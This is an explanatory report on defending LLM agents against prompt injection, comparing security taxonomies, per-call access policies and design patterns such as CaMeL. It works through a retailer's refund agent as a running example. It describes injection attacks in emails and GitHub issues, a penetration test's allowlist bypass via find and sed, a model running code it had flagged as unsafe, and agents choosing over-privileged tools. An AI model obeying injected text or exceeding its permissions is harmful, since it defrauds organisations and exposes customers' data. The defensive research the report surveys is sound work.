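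In 2020 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, run by the foundation of the non-profit MITRE, mapped this catalogue's controls to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of methods that attackers use against computer systems. The mapping predates LLM agents, but it established the basic form of the newer schemes, in which one control can address many attacks and one attack can require many controls.

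### The same six risks in four schemes

The table compares the main recommendations for six risks. The numbers in the ARC column are control levels. The table reproduces ARC's pairings as the register lists them, including those that seem misplaced.

| Risk | Khoo and colleagues (ARC) | OWASP | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Google (SAIF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | From websites: structured search (0), injection detector (0), trusted sites (1) | Fewer tools, output checks, detection of changed goals | Input checks, injection filters, clear order of priority among instructions | Input and output filters, adversarial training |
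| Tool misuse | Human confirmation of high-impact actions (0), log of tool calls (1) | Tool access rules, sandboxes, rate limits, user approval | Approved tool list, narrow permissions, human approval | Least privilege, user approval, output filters, logs |
| Stolen credentials | Fraud detection (2), web-content filter (1); both seem misplaced | Short-lived credentials, extra login checks, alerts on unusual behaviour | Separate keys for each agent, credentials that expire with the job | No separate entry |
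| Memory poisoning | Rules on what memory may hold (0), content filter (1), log of changes (2) | Checks before saving, separate sessions, rollback | Little specific advice; monitoring of memory use | No separate entry; data poisoning controls concern models and their training data |
| Compromised components | Sandbox tests of new tool servers (0), trusted developers only (0) | Digital signatures, component inventories, sandboxes | Trusted registry, approved tools and versions | Least privilege, integrity checks |
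| Untraceable actions | Regular log review (0), explicit sub-goals (2) | Tamper-proof logs, real-time anomaly detection | Unified audit logs that agents cannot alter | No separate entry; logs count against other risks |
| Rank of monitoring | Level 0, 1 or 2, depending on the risk | Unranked; in all three classes | "Essential prerequisite" | Unranked; threat detection applies to every risk |

The schemes agree most on controls for compromised components. All four call for the organisation to check where a component came from or whether somebody has altered it, and most add isolation or restricted access. These are long-standing practices in ordinary software security, which may explain the agreement.

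The four taxonomies differ more on prompt injection. All of them recommend some way of screening text, and OWASP also suggests giving the agent fewer tools. Most of them put the measures that would cap the damage in the row for tool misuse. For the retailer, prompt injection and tool misuse are two stages of one event, since the fraudster's email manipulates the model and the model then misuses the refund tool. The retailer should read both rows together and look for its primary control in the tool misuse row.

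How highly a taxonomy ranks monitoring depends partly on what it counts as a risk. ARC and OWASP treat the inability to trace an action as a separate risk, and logging is naturally the main control for it. Google's taxonomy doesn't list this risk. It includes logging as one of several controls against rogue actions and data disclosure, alongside permissions and user approval. The same log can therefore look essential in one taxonomy and supplementary in another, even without any disagreement about what it does.

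ARC's ranking of different logs is harder to explain. Recording all of a model's inputs and outputs is at Level 0, recording its choice of tools at Level 1, and recording changes to its memory at Level 2. Yet according to the guidance in LatticeFlow's copy of the register, memory poisoning becomes "extremely difficult" to detect and investigate without detailed audit logs. An organisation that adopted only the compulsory controls might have a complete transcript of the day an agent applied a false refund policy, but no direct record of who had put the policy in the agent's memory, so it would have to search months of transcripts to find out.

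### Labels that do not match timing

OWASP defines its three classes as prevention (proactive), response (reactive) and monitoring (detective). Many of the labels it gives to individual controls fit neither these definitions nor the timing test.

| Measure | OWASP's label | Class by timing |
|---|---|---|
| User approval before a financial tool call | Reactive | Preventive, because the call waits |
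| Human check before privileged code runs | Reactive | Preventive |
| Limit on simultaneous system changes | Detective | Preventive |
| Automatic suspension of a process that uses too many resources | Detective | Corrective for the overuse so far, preventive for any more |
| Log of memory access | Proactive | Detective |
| Log of tool calls | Reactive | Detective |
| Tamper-proof log of decisions | Detective | Detective |

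OWASP puts logging in all three of its classes, although a log does much the same thing in each playbook. The labels may describe when an organisation should set a measure up, or which part of the playbook it supports. Installing a memory log is proactive in the sense that the log must exist before an attack to be useful. By that reasoning, though, almost every control is proactive, including the approval step that OWASP calls reactive.

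The headings are also confusing. OWASP labels one part of the tool playbook detective but titles it "Prevent AI Resource Exhaustion and Supply Chain Compromise", and that part includes both monitoring and hard limits.

The labels could lead to a bad decision. A retailer with a small budget might sensibly pay for all the proactive measures before any reactive ones. It would then have a log of memory access but no approval step for refunds. The retailer can avoid this by ignoring the labels and applying the timing test to each measure.

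### What evidence supports the matches?

The evidence that the risks are real is much stronger than the evidence that the recommended controls reduce them. Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep a risk in the register only if research or a real case supports it. An earlier list, GovTech Singapore's *Baseline Risks*, gives a source for 19 of its 21 risks. One source, a study by Yang and colleagues, found that prompts with missing details were twice as likely to perform worse after the model or wording changed, with accuracy sometimes dropping by more than 20%. That is a good reason to worry about vague instructions, but it doesn't show that ARC's Level 0 control, a clear statement of the agent's role and limits, would remove the problem.

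GovTech has no corresponding rule for controls. It asks that each control be actionable, measurable and linked to at least one risk, and it suggests reading the research on how well such measures work. "Measurable" means that someone can check whether the control is in place, not whether it helps. LatticeFlow's version has a space for pass/fail tests for each control, but no tests have been filled in.

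In their comparison of frameworks, Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has had no empirical evaluation. They also say that OWASP's guide rests on practitioners' examples without formal evaluation, and that Google's approach has no formal benchmarks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate their five categories with invented scenarios, and say that weaknesses in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Apparently, nobody has compared organisations that follow one of these schemes with similar ones that don't.

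The schemes draw on one another, which weakens the support their agreement provides. Khoo and colleagues cite both OWASP and Google. The Five Eyes agencies direct readers to OWASP for up-to-date lists of risks, and OWASP says its taxonomy builds on work by NIST, academics and companies. When all four schemes recommend logging, the retailer learns what people in the field believe but does not have four independent findings.

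Some matches between controls and risks need little experimental support because they follow from how the control works. The $50 ceiling on refunds is one example, and key expiry is another, since a thief can't use an expired key. The retailer still has to test that the service enforces the limit and that there is no other way to get the money, but these are ordinary software tests with definite answers.

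Two of ARC's Level 0 controls rely on a model's judgement. One places markers around untrusted text and instructs the model to treat everything inside them as data. The guidance in LatticeFlow's copy describes this as "not a complete defence". The other is an injection detector. Detectors sharply reduced successful attacks in both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which gives some support for assigning this control to injection risk, but the detector tested in AgentDyn also stopped the agent from completing any tasks.

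Those results are for particular detectors, and GovTech does not prescribe which detector to use. Still, a retailer could adopt a control that "cannot be waived" and find that its agent no longer answers customers. Before giving any control from a register a central role, the retailer should test it on its own emails, with and without attacks, and count the fraudulent refunds that get through and the honest customers who get no reply.

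## How much harm does restricting an agent's access prevent?

Restricting an agent's access can stop a fraudulent refund even when nobody has recognised the fraud. On the AgentDojo benchmark, systems that check each tool call against a policy have cut attack success rates from 16–40% to 1–5%. They work less well when the agent's next step properly depends on an outsider's message, as in customer support. A retailer using an agent for customer support also needs fixed limits that apply regardless of what an email says.

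### What each restriction does

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data it returns, and how much authority one agent can hand to another. No single mechanism covers all of these levels, and different software enforces each one.

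| Restriction | What enforces it | Setting for the support agent | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The agent's software | Read mail, look up an account, issue a refund, send a reply | Any other action, such as deleting an account |
| Per-call authorisation | A policy program between the agent and its tools | Refund only orders the sender placed, up to $1,000 a day in total | Refunds on other people's orders; long runs of small refunds |
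| Scoped, short-lived credential | The payment service | Refund up to $50 to the card that paid; the key expires after 15 minutes | A $900 refund; later use of a stolen key |
| Acting with the user's rights | The customer database | Return only the sender's own record | Reading other customers' records |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Open only the agent's own working files | Reading keys and files elsewhere on the server |
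| Egress limit (on outgoing network traffic) | A firewall | Connect only to the mailbox, the database and the payment service | Uploading records to an attacker's server |

An allowlist is the simplest of these, but a $40 refund and a $900 refund use the same tool, so a list of tool names permits both or neither. Per-call authorisation also checks the arguments, such as the amount and the order number. The AWS guidance *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a policy before it runs, and passing along the agent's identity and the context of the user who started the work. The customer database can then apply the customer's rights instead of the agent's, which removes much of the agent's ambient authority.

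This works only if the retailer knows who the customer is. Anyone can type a false sender address, so the mail server has to verify it. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's mailbox still gets that customer's rights.

Where a check runs also matters. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, warns that a logged-in user can bypass checks in client software by intercepting its traffic. Similarly, a compromised component inside the support agent might skip a refund limit in the agent's own software, but not one that the payment service enforces. Narrow credentials, however, require infrastructure to manage them and can complicate workflows, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026).

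Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers and orders of up to $2,000, and the agent can issue one refund a minute. Without restrictions, a fraudster who controlled the agent's tools for twelve hours overnight could take $1.44 million and copy all 200,000 customer records. With the settings in the table, he could take at most $2,000, because the night spans two days, each with its own limit, and only in payments of up to $50 to cards that had already paid the retailer. He could read only the records of customers who wrote in that night, perhaps 300 people.

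The egress limit does not stop the agent from emailing a record to a stranger, because the agent must be able to reach the mailbox. The retailer also needs a rule, checked on every call, that the agent can reply only to the person who wrote in.

### Policies that check every tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's access by checking each tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, ordinary software that can prove statements about rules, then checks whether each change would permit any new call. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically.

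In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the LLM proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, a change that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

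With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its tasks about as often as before. Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions in this test, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without any updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules that the LLM wrote before it read any untrusted text. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

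*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use instead of setting rules for the tools' arguments. It labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. While the agent is only reading, it keeps all the low-risk tools. When the agent proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it asked for, and a second LLM judges each call from a short summary of the task's progress. If the agent proposes both kinds at once, the high-risk calls have to wait. The summary draws partly on what the tools returned, so an attacker's text could still influence the judge indirectly.

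In Betser and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, and the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack rose from 71% to 77%. The agent took about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much to run. Shi and colleagues started from a much higher attack success rate with the same model, so the two studies' final rates are not directly comparable.

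Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM made the agent visit a web page. This kind of attack succeeded about half the time in the 21 tasks where it appeared, while only three to five of the other 606 attacks succeeded. AgenTRIM treated opening a page as low-risk because it counts as reading. But an agent can send a customer's record to an attacker by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so a web-browsing tool needs an egress limit even if it can't change anything.

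### Tasks in which the email decides

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that Progent's updates might loosen its restrictions when a tool returns hostile text. *Trident* (2026) has since tested this on a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, untrusted content decides part of what the agent should do. In one, the user asks the agent to deal with an invoice and several requests in a caterer's email. Some of the attacks add one more request to the email, written in its author's voice.

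The same study retested Progent on AgentDojo and introduced its own system, also called Trident. In Trident, neither the LLM that writes the policy nor the LLM that plans the task ever reads untrusted text. The table gives results for when the user approves everything.

| System and benchmark | Models | Tested by | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
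| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained |
| AgenTRIM, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Betser and colleagues | 24.3% → 2.3% | 60.4% → 69.2% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | *Trident* | 34.1% → 4.6% | 56.9% → 64.0% |
| Progent, ReplanInject | Four models | *Trident* | 12.9–68.1% → 7.0–41.8% | 20.2–68.1% → 33.9–68.7% |
| Trident, ReplanInject | The same four | *Trident* | 12.9–68.1% → 3.4–4.8% | 20.2–68.1% → 54.2–74.2% |

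Progent still helped on ReplanInject, but far less than on AgentDojo. Even if a user had rejected every request that named the attacker's target, between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks would have succeeded. A likely reason is that an update can grant a general permission, such as allowing payments to any account, without naming the account the attacker will use.

Trident did much better, although its developers also created the benchmark, which tests the problem Trident was meant to solve. It cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task, compared with $0.01 to $0.10 for Progent and less than $0.05 for an agent without a defence. That price might be reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, but not for one that sorts tickets.

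All these tests used older models. *Trident* avoided the newest ones because their developers train them to resist this kind of injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, so an access policy could not improve its score. But 12.9% of attacks still succeeded against the undefended model on ReplanInject, whose tasks resemble the support agent's.

### What penetration testers found

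A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary agent systems in 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether commercial products with formal security reviews had the same weaknesses as open-source agents, and they found that both systems did.

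The first system was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could file a report could attack the assistant by hiding instructions in the report's formatting, where a person reading the page would not see them. The attack began once the project's owner tagged the report for the assistant.

The assistant could run only commands on an allowlist, and its developers had banned certain options for those commands. But two of the allowed commands, `find` and `sed`, have lesser-known features that run other programs. The developers had not blocked these features, so the testers could run any command they liked. They then made the server connect to their own machine, which let them control the server. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects registered with the assistant.

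Several restrictions were missing or too weak, and each would have limited the attack at a different point. A stricter allowlist might have kept the testers from running their own commands. Limits on outbound connections would have blocked the one to their machine, and narrower storage permissions would have kept them out of the other projects. The assistant could still have leaked something through its GitHub comments, because its task required posting them.

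The second system let customers build and publish their own chatbots. It ran customers' Python code in a container, a packaged environment meant to be separate from the rest of the server. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and few limits on the operating system functions programs could use. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. At one point the model identified the testers' code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

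Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They would give the agent's account few permissions, allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, and keep unnecessary tools and secrets out of the container. They would also make tool permissions depend on the user, the data and the current task, because a fixed role is too broad for a program that chooses its actions as it runs. Finally, they recommend sanitizing inputs and outputs and logging the agent's internal steps.

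They also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It had many more defences than the two commercial systems, including allowlists and sandboxes. By default, however, its main session ran outside a sandbox with all the user's rights, so an injected instruction could in theory have changed its settings and switched off its defences. An agent should not be able to edit the policy that restricts it.

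Two penetration tests can't show how common these weaknesses are, and the researchers did not repeat the attacks with the restrictions in place. The tests do show that an organisation can have an allowlist, a container and a security review and still leave an agent with a very large blast radius.

Stricter environments can also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents with scoped credentials, limits on outgoing traffic, read-only files and no administrator rights, and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model. The retailer would have to measure the effect on its own agent.

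### Harm within the permissions

A $40 refund for a falsely reported broken parcel is within every limit in the first table. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that need only the permissions the task needs. They therefore removed two AgentDojo attacks from their tests, both of which steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another. *Why Trust Your Agent?* also found that, in healthcare, a more controlled workflow reduced the success of other attacks, but attackers could still manipulate a diagnosis through the data fields the agent had to read.

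Restrictions on tools don't control what the agent writes, either. The support agent could promise a customer a refund the retailer never agreed to, using only its permission to send a reply.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent that can look up accounts and send email can leak a customer's record. A rule that checks one call at a time may allow both calls. Trident's policies can restrict the order and number of calls, and can compare a call with earlier ones. The retailer could use such a comparison to require that any record in a reply belong to the person receiving it.

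Combinations are harder to see when they involve several agents. If one agent can read customer records and another can post to the company's website, neither can publish the records alone, but they can if the first passes them to the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations when an organisation assigns permissions, before any agent runs.

Permissions also go out of date. Expiring credentials solve part of the problem, but a renewed credential may carry the same excessive rights, and the tools can change. Betser and colleagues simulated an outdated tool list by hiding 5 of an agent's 20 tools. An automated search found only about a fifth of the hidden tools without help. When the search had a list of tools to check for, coverage of the complete inventory rose to about 94%. An organisation that doesn't know what its agent can do is unlikely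 to restrict it well, so somebody should update the tool list whenever the agent changes.

### Why the right policy is hard to write

A phone app's developer can decide in advance which permissions it needs because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. But by then it has read the page, so any software that uses the whole conversation to work out the new permissions may be reading text written by an attacker.

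Sometimes there is no single narrowest policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found more than one minimal set of permissions, each allowing different operations, for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. For example, two permissions might both let an agent read a calendar, but one also lets it delete events and the other also lets it read contacts. Neither is narrower, so somebody has to decide which extra access is less dangerous.

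The hardest case is a request like "Do what Jane's email says". *Trident* argues that no policy can always tell the user's intentions from an attacker's here, because the user has not stated any. When the user approved everything, Trident let through 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on the three tasks of this kind.

The retailer can avoid giving its agent such an open request by deciding in advance that customers may email to ask for a refund, a replacement or information about their own orders. Trident uses a similar idea, called a policy template. An administrator might write a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's own supplier records. The supplier's email can affect which of the listed accounts the agent pays, but it cannot add a new account. The equivalent rule for the support agent would allow a refund on an order in the sender's own purchase history,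 to the card used to pay for it.

### Can a model write the policy?

Open-ended tasks usually rely on policies written by an LLM, because nobody can write one by hand for every request. The failure of attacks in a benchmark doesn't by itself show that the retailer can trust these policies, since an agent may ignore a malicious email even when the policy would have allowed the attack.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the policies directly in *Ajar*. They generated 10,471 possible tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, most of which the tasks did not need, and checked whether each defence would allow each call. They gave more weight to unnecessary calls that were irreversible or affected other people or money, so an unwanted transfer counted 27 times as much as an unwanted look at a calendar.

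The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the policies. AC4A writes one policy per task, Permission Assistant judges one call at a time, and CaMeL tracks where each value came from. In auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a model decides whether to allow a call without asking the user. The first and last rows are reference points that Sharma and colleagues built from the correct answers.

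| Defence | Unnecessary access left open, weighted by harm | AgentDojo attacks it would permit | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list of tool names for each task | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | 100% | – |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | – | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 72% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 90% | No change |
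| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 70% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 96% | −11.3 points |
| Correct tools and arguments for each task | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | 91% | – |

Even a list of allowed tool names would block 84% of the attacks, if somebody knew exactly which tools each task needed. Rules that restrict tool arguments do much better. Progent's model-written policies blocked about 94% of the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, which is a good result for a system that needs no separate policy from the user. However, those policies still allowed about 50 times as much unnecessary access as the correct rules did.

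In one banking task, the user asks the agent to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent would have allowed that change, but also changes to 0.01, zero or 12,000. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount, while CaMeL rejected all four amounts. For the retailer, a control as loose as Progent's could let the agent refund $400 instead of $40.

When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical inputs, the defences made the same decision for 91% to 98% of calls. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Progent left more unnecessary access open and blocked more of the calls that tasks needed. These scores are somewhat uncertain because AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest came from Sharma and colleagues' rules about what each task required.

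Asking the agent itself to respect its permissions looks less promising. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In its prompt-injection pairs, models that could see where each request came from refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorised ones. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), earlier work found that models often choose a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a weaker one temporarily fails. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports the same tendency in a test of ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

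A model-written policy is useful for narrowing an agent's access but too unreliable to set the outer limit. Progent and Trident both let an organisation write fixed rules that a task's policy cannot override. These rules made little difference to Trident's scores. Without them, attack success on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1 rose only from 4.1% to 5.8% when the user approved everything. Their main value is limiting the damage when the model and the user are both wrong. If an LLM writes a rule that allows refunds of any size and an employee approves it, the payment service will still reject any refund above a fixed limit of $50.

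The retailer can test this without waiting for an email that fools its model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as though the attacker had taken complete control of the model. The retailer could do the same in a test system by submitting a $900 refund, a lookup of another customer's account, a reply to a stranger, and a twenty-first $50 refund on the same day. The first three should fail every time, and the last should fail because the previous twenty refunds have used up the $1,000 daily limit.

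## How much protection comes from the way an agent is designed?

A design-level control arranges an agent's parts and data flows to rule out a class of attack. With such a control, the retailer can prevent the fraudster from getting the $900 refund even if his hidden text completely deceives a model. In tests, the strictest designs have stopped all or nearly all prompt injections, but they have often kept agents from completing many ordinary tasks too. They also do little to stop a customer from getting a refund by lying about a broken parcel.

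### Keeping dangerous capabilities apart

The simplest design rule is to avoid combining certain capabilities in one agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from such an agent by placing instructions in the untrusted content that tell it to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft, even if the model can be fooled. Outside communication includes opening a web page, loading an image and giving the user a link to click.

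Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

The main difference is that Willison's rule covers stolen data, while Meta's also covers harmful actions. An agent that read complaints and issued refunds without seeing any private data would satisfy Willison's rule but could still pay the fraudster. It would probably break Meta's rule, since a payment service is a sensitive system. Meta also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check on them. An agent may change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it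 opens internal files.

In his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram of its Agents Rule of Two marks the combination of A (processing untrusted input) and C (changing state or communicating externally) as safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts to a company's public website may have no private data to leak, but a stranger could still make it publish something damaging. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

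The support agent has all three properties. The retailer could have an employee approve every refund and reply, but then the agent would save much less work. The alternative is to divide the agent into two parts and allow only the one that never reads the email to act.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways of making this division. Their shared principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

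| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
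| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

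Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Their chatbot can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. An emailed demand for $900 could at most trigger one of the listed actions. But the chatbot can't refund a duplicate charge unless the retailer adds a refund action, with the necessary checks in ordinary code.

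### A refund in CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. It fixes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document, using the address in their meeting notes. The model without tools extracts the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan is correct.

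In the support inbox, the retailer's trusted request is to handle the next ticket, refund duplicate charges and pass everything else to an employee. The customer's email is untrusted data. CaMeL would process the ticket in four steps.

**A fixed plan.** A privileged model, which sees the retailer's request but never the email, writes a short program. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, and a simplified version might look like this:

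```
email   = read_mail(next_ticket)
problem = quarantined_model("What is the problem?", email.body,
                            choices=["duplicate charge", "other"])
account = look_up_account(email.verified_sender)
charge  = find_duplicate_charge(account)
if problem == "duplicate charge" and charge:
    issue_refund(charge.order, charge.amount, charge.card)
else:
    send_to_employee(email)
```

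A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted email. It has no tools, and in this example it can return only one of two answers.

An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, labels each value with its source and who may read it. The label on the answer in `problem` shows that it came from an outsider's email, and the label on the amount shows that it came from the retailer's records. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.

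Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data's labels against a policy. The retailer's policy might require that a refund's amount and card come from the retailer's own records. If a call breaks this rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks an employee about it.

The customer charged twice for a $40 order gets her $40 back. The fraudster's hidden text may completely deceive the quarantined model, but it can at most make the model answer "duplicate charge". The program then finds no duplicate in his account and sends the ticket to an employee, whom he would have to deceive to get a refund.

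A less carefully written program might have taken the refund amount from the quarantined model. The model could then return 900, but the number would have the email's label, and the interpreter would stop the payment.

A policy against any untrusted influence would block every refund, though, because the category comes from the email and affects whether the refund happens. The retailer has to make an exception for the category, which is fairly safe because the category can only be one of two phrases.

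The interpreter checks each tool call only when it reaches that call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before any large refund. If a path through the program breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

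### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses information-flow control but lets the model choose each step as it works. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to tools without reading. If the model reads one, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tool calls.

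On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 through, about as many as got through a simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start. Hiding the data therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed the benchmark had scored wrongly.

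*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses AgentDojo's 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks to show when CaMeL-like systems need labels and policies as well as a program fixed in advance. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so fixing the program in advance is generally enough. In the other 47, the program already contains the calls the attacker needs, so only labels and policies can stop the attack.

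The table adds later tests. *SecureClaw* reran CaMeL, as did Garby and colleagues, whose own agent is Randori. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, and test it on WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages.

| System and benchmark | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
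| FIDES, AgentDojo | Costa and colleagues | 152 without defence, 0 with | 70–99% without, 41–59% with, depending on the setting |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Garby and colleagues | 1 of 240 completed runs with policies off, 0 of 231 with them on | 66.7% with policies off, 37.5% with them on |
| Randori, AgentDojo banking, three models | Garby and colleagues | 2 of 1,296 | 65–75% |
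| Prudentia, WASP, four models | Kolluri and colleagues | 15–61% without defence, 0% with | 25–73% without, 50–85% with (under attack) |

The security results are consistent, but the effect on usefulness varies widely. Prudentia raised task completion because the injected text no longer distracted the model. But WASP's ordinary tasks are only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. Part of the variation for CaMeL may come from how carefully testers set it up. Its planning model must write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't provide.

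CaMeL is also slow and expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL, against 4.3 seconds for its own system, which lets through somewhat more attacks. A customer waiting for an email reply would hardly notice the delay, but the cost of the extra tokens would add up over thousands of tickets.

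As with access policies, these designs add little protection on standard tests when the model is already strong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested 949 attacks against a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded even without CaMeL. Against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these low rates may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested. The design's advantage for a retailer is that its protection does not depend on how the model reacts to a new attack.

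### What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions

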